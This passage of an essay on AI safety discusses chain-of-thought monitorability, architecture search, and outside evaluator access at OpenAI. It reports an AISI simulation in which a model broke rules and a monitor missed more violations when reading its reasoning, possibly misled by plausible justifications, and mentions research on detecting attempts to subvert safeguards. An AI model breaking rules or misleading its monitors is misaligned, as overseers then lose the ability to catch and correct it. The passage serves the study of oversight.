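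Scoring monitorability itself would be harder. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures, legibility and coverage, that a language model can quickly apply with a prompt. But the candidates in an architecture search are usually too small to reason in text. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights that rarely used the cues and didn't reliably follow instructions. A search might also find designs that score well on these measures but are hard to monitor. None of the searches from NASNet to ASI-Arch scored readability, so there is no direct evidence that this approach would work.

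A more efficient design could also free up compute for longer written reasoning. According to the business site Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more compute. A developer could use a tenfold efficiency gain to provide that extra compute, but competition gives it a reason to use the gain to increase capability instead.

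More written reasoning doesn't guarantee better monitoring, though. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't explain the result or say how many records were checked. A plausible justification may have misled the monitor. If so, losing the chain of thought would harm monitoring less than it seems, at least with monitors of this kind.

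Cheaper training would plausibly help safety researchers, who mostly work with small models, but the evidence for this is indirect. Wang and colleagues were limited mainly by the small number of open looped models that can reason well. A more efficient architecture wouldn't fix that unless someone released a model that used it.

The best-supported argument is that adopting an unfamiliar architecture takes long enough for people to examine it first. OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability before release. But it released the model anyway, with additional monitoring, and outsiders had only two days between the leak and the launch.

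OpenAI has since agreed to give some outsiders earlier access. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, and a team of six from Apollo will spend four months on questions including whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for its conclusions, much as Anthropic did with METR's report.
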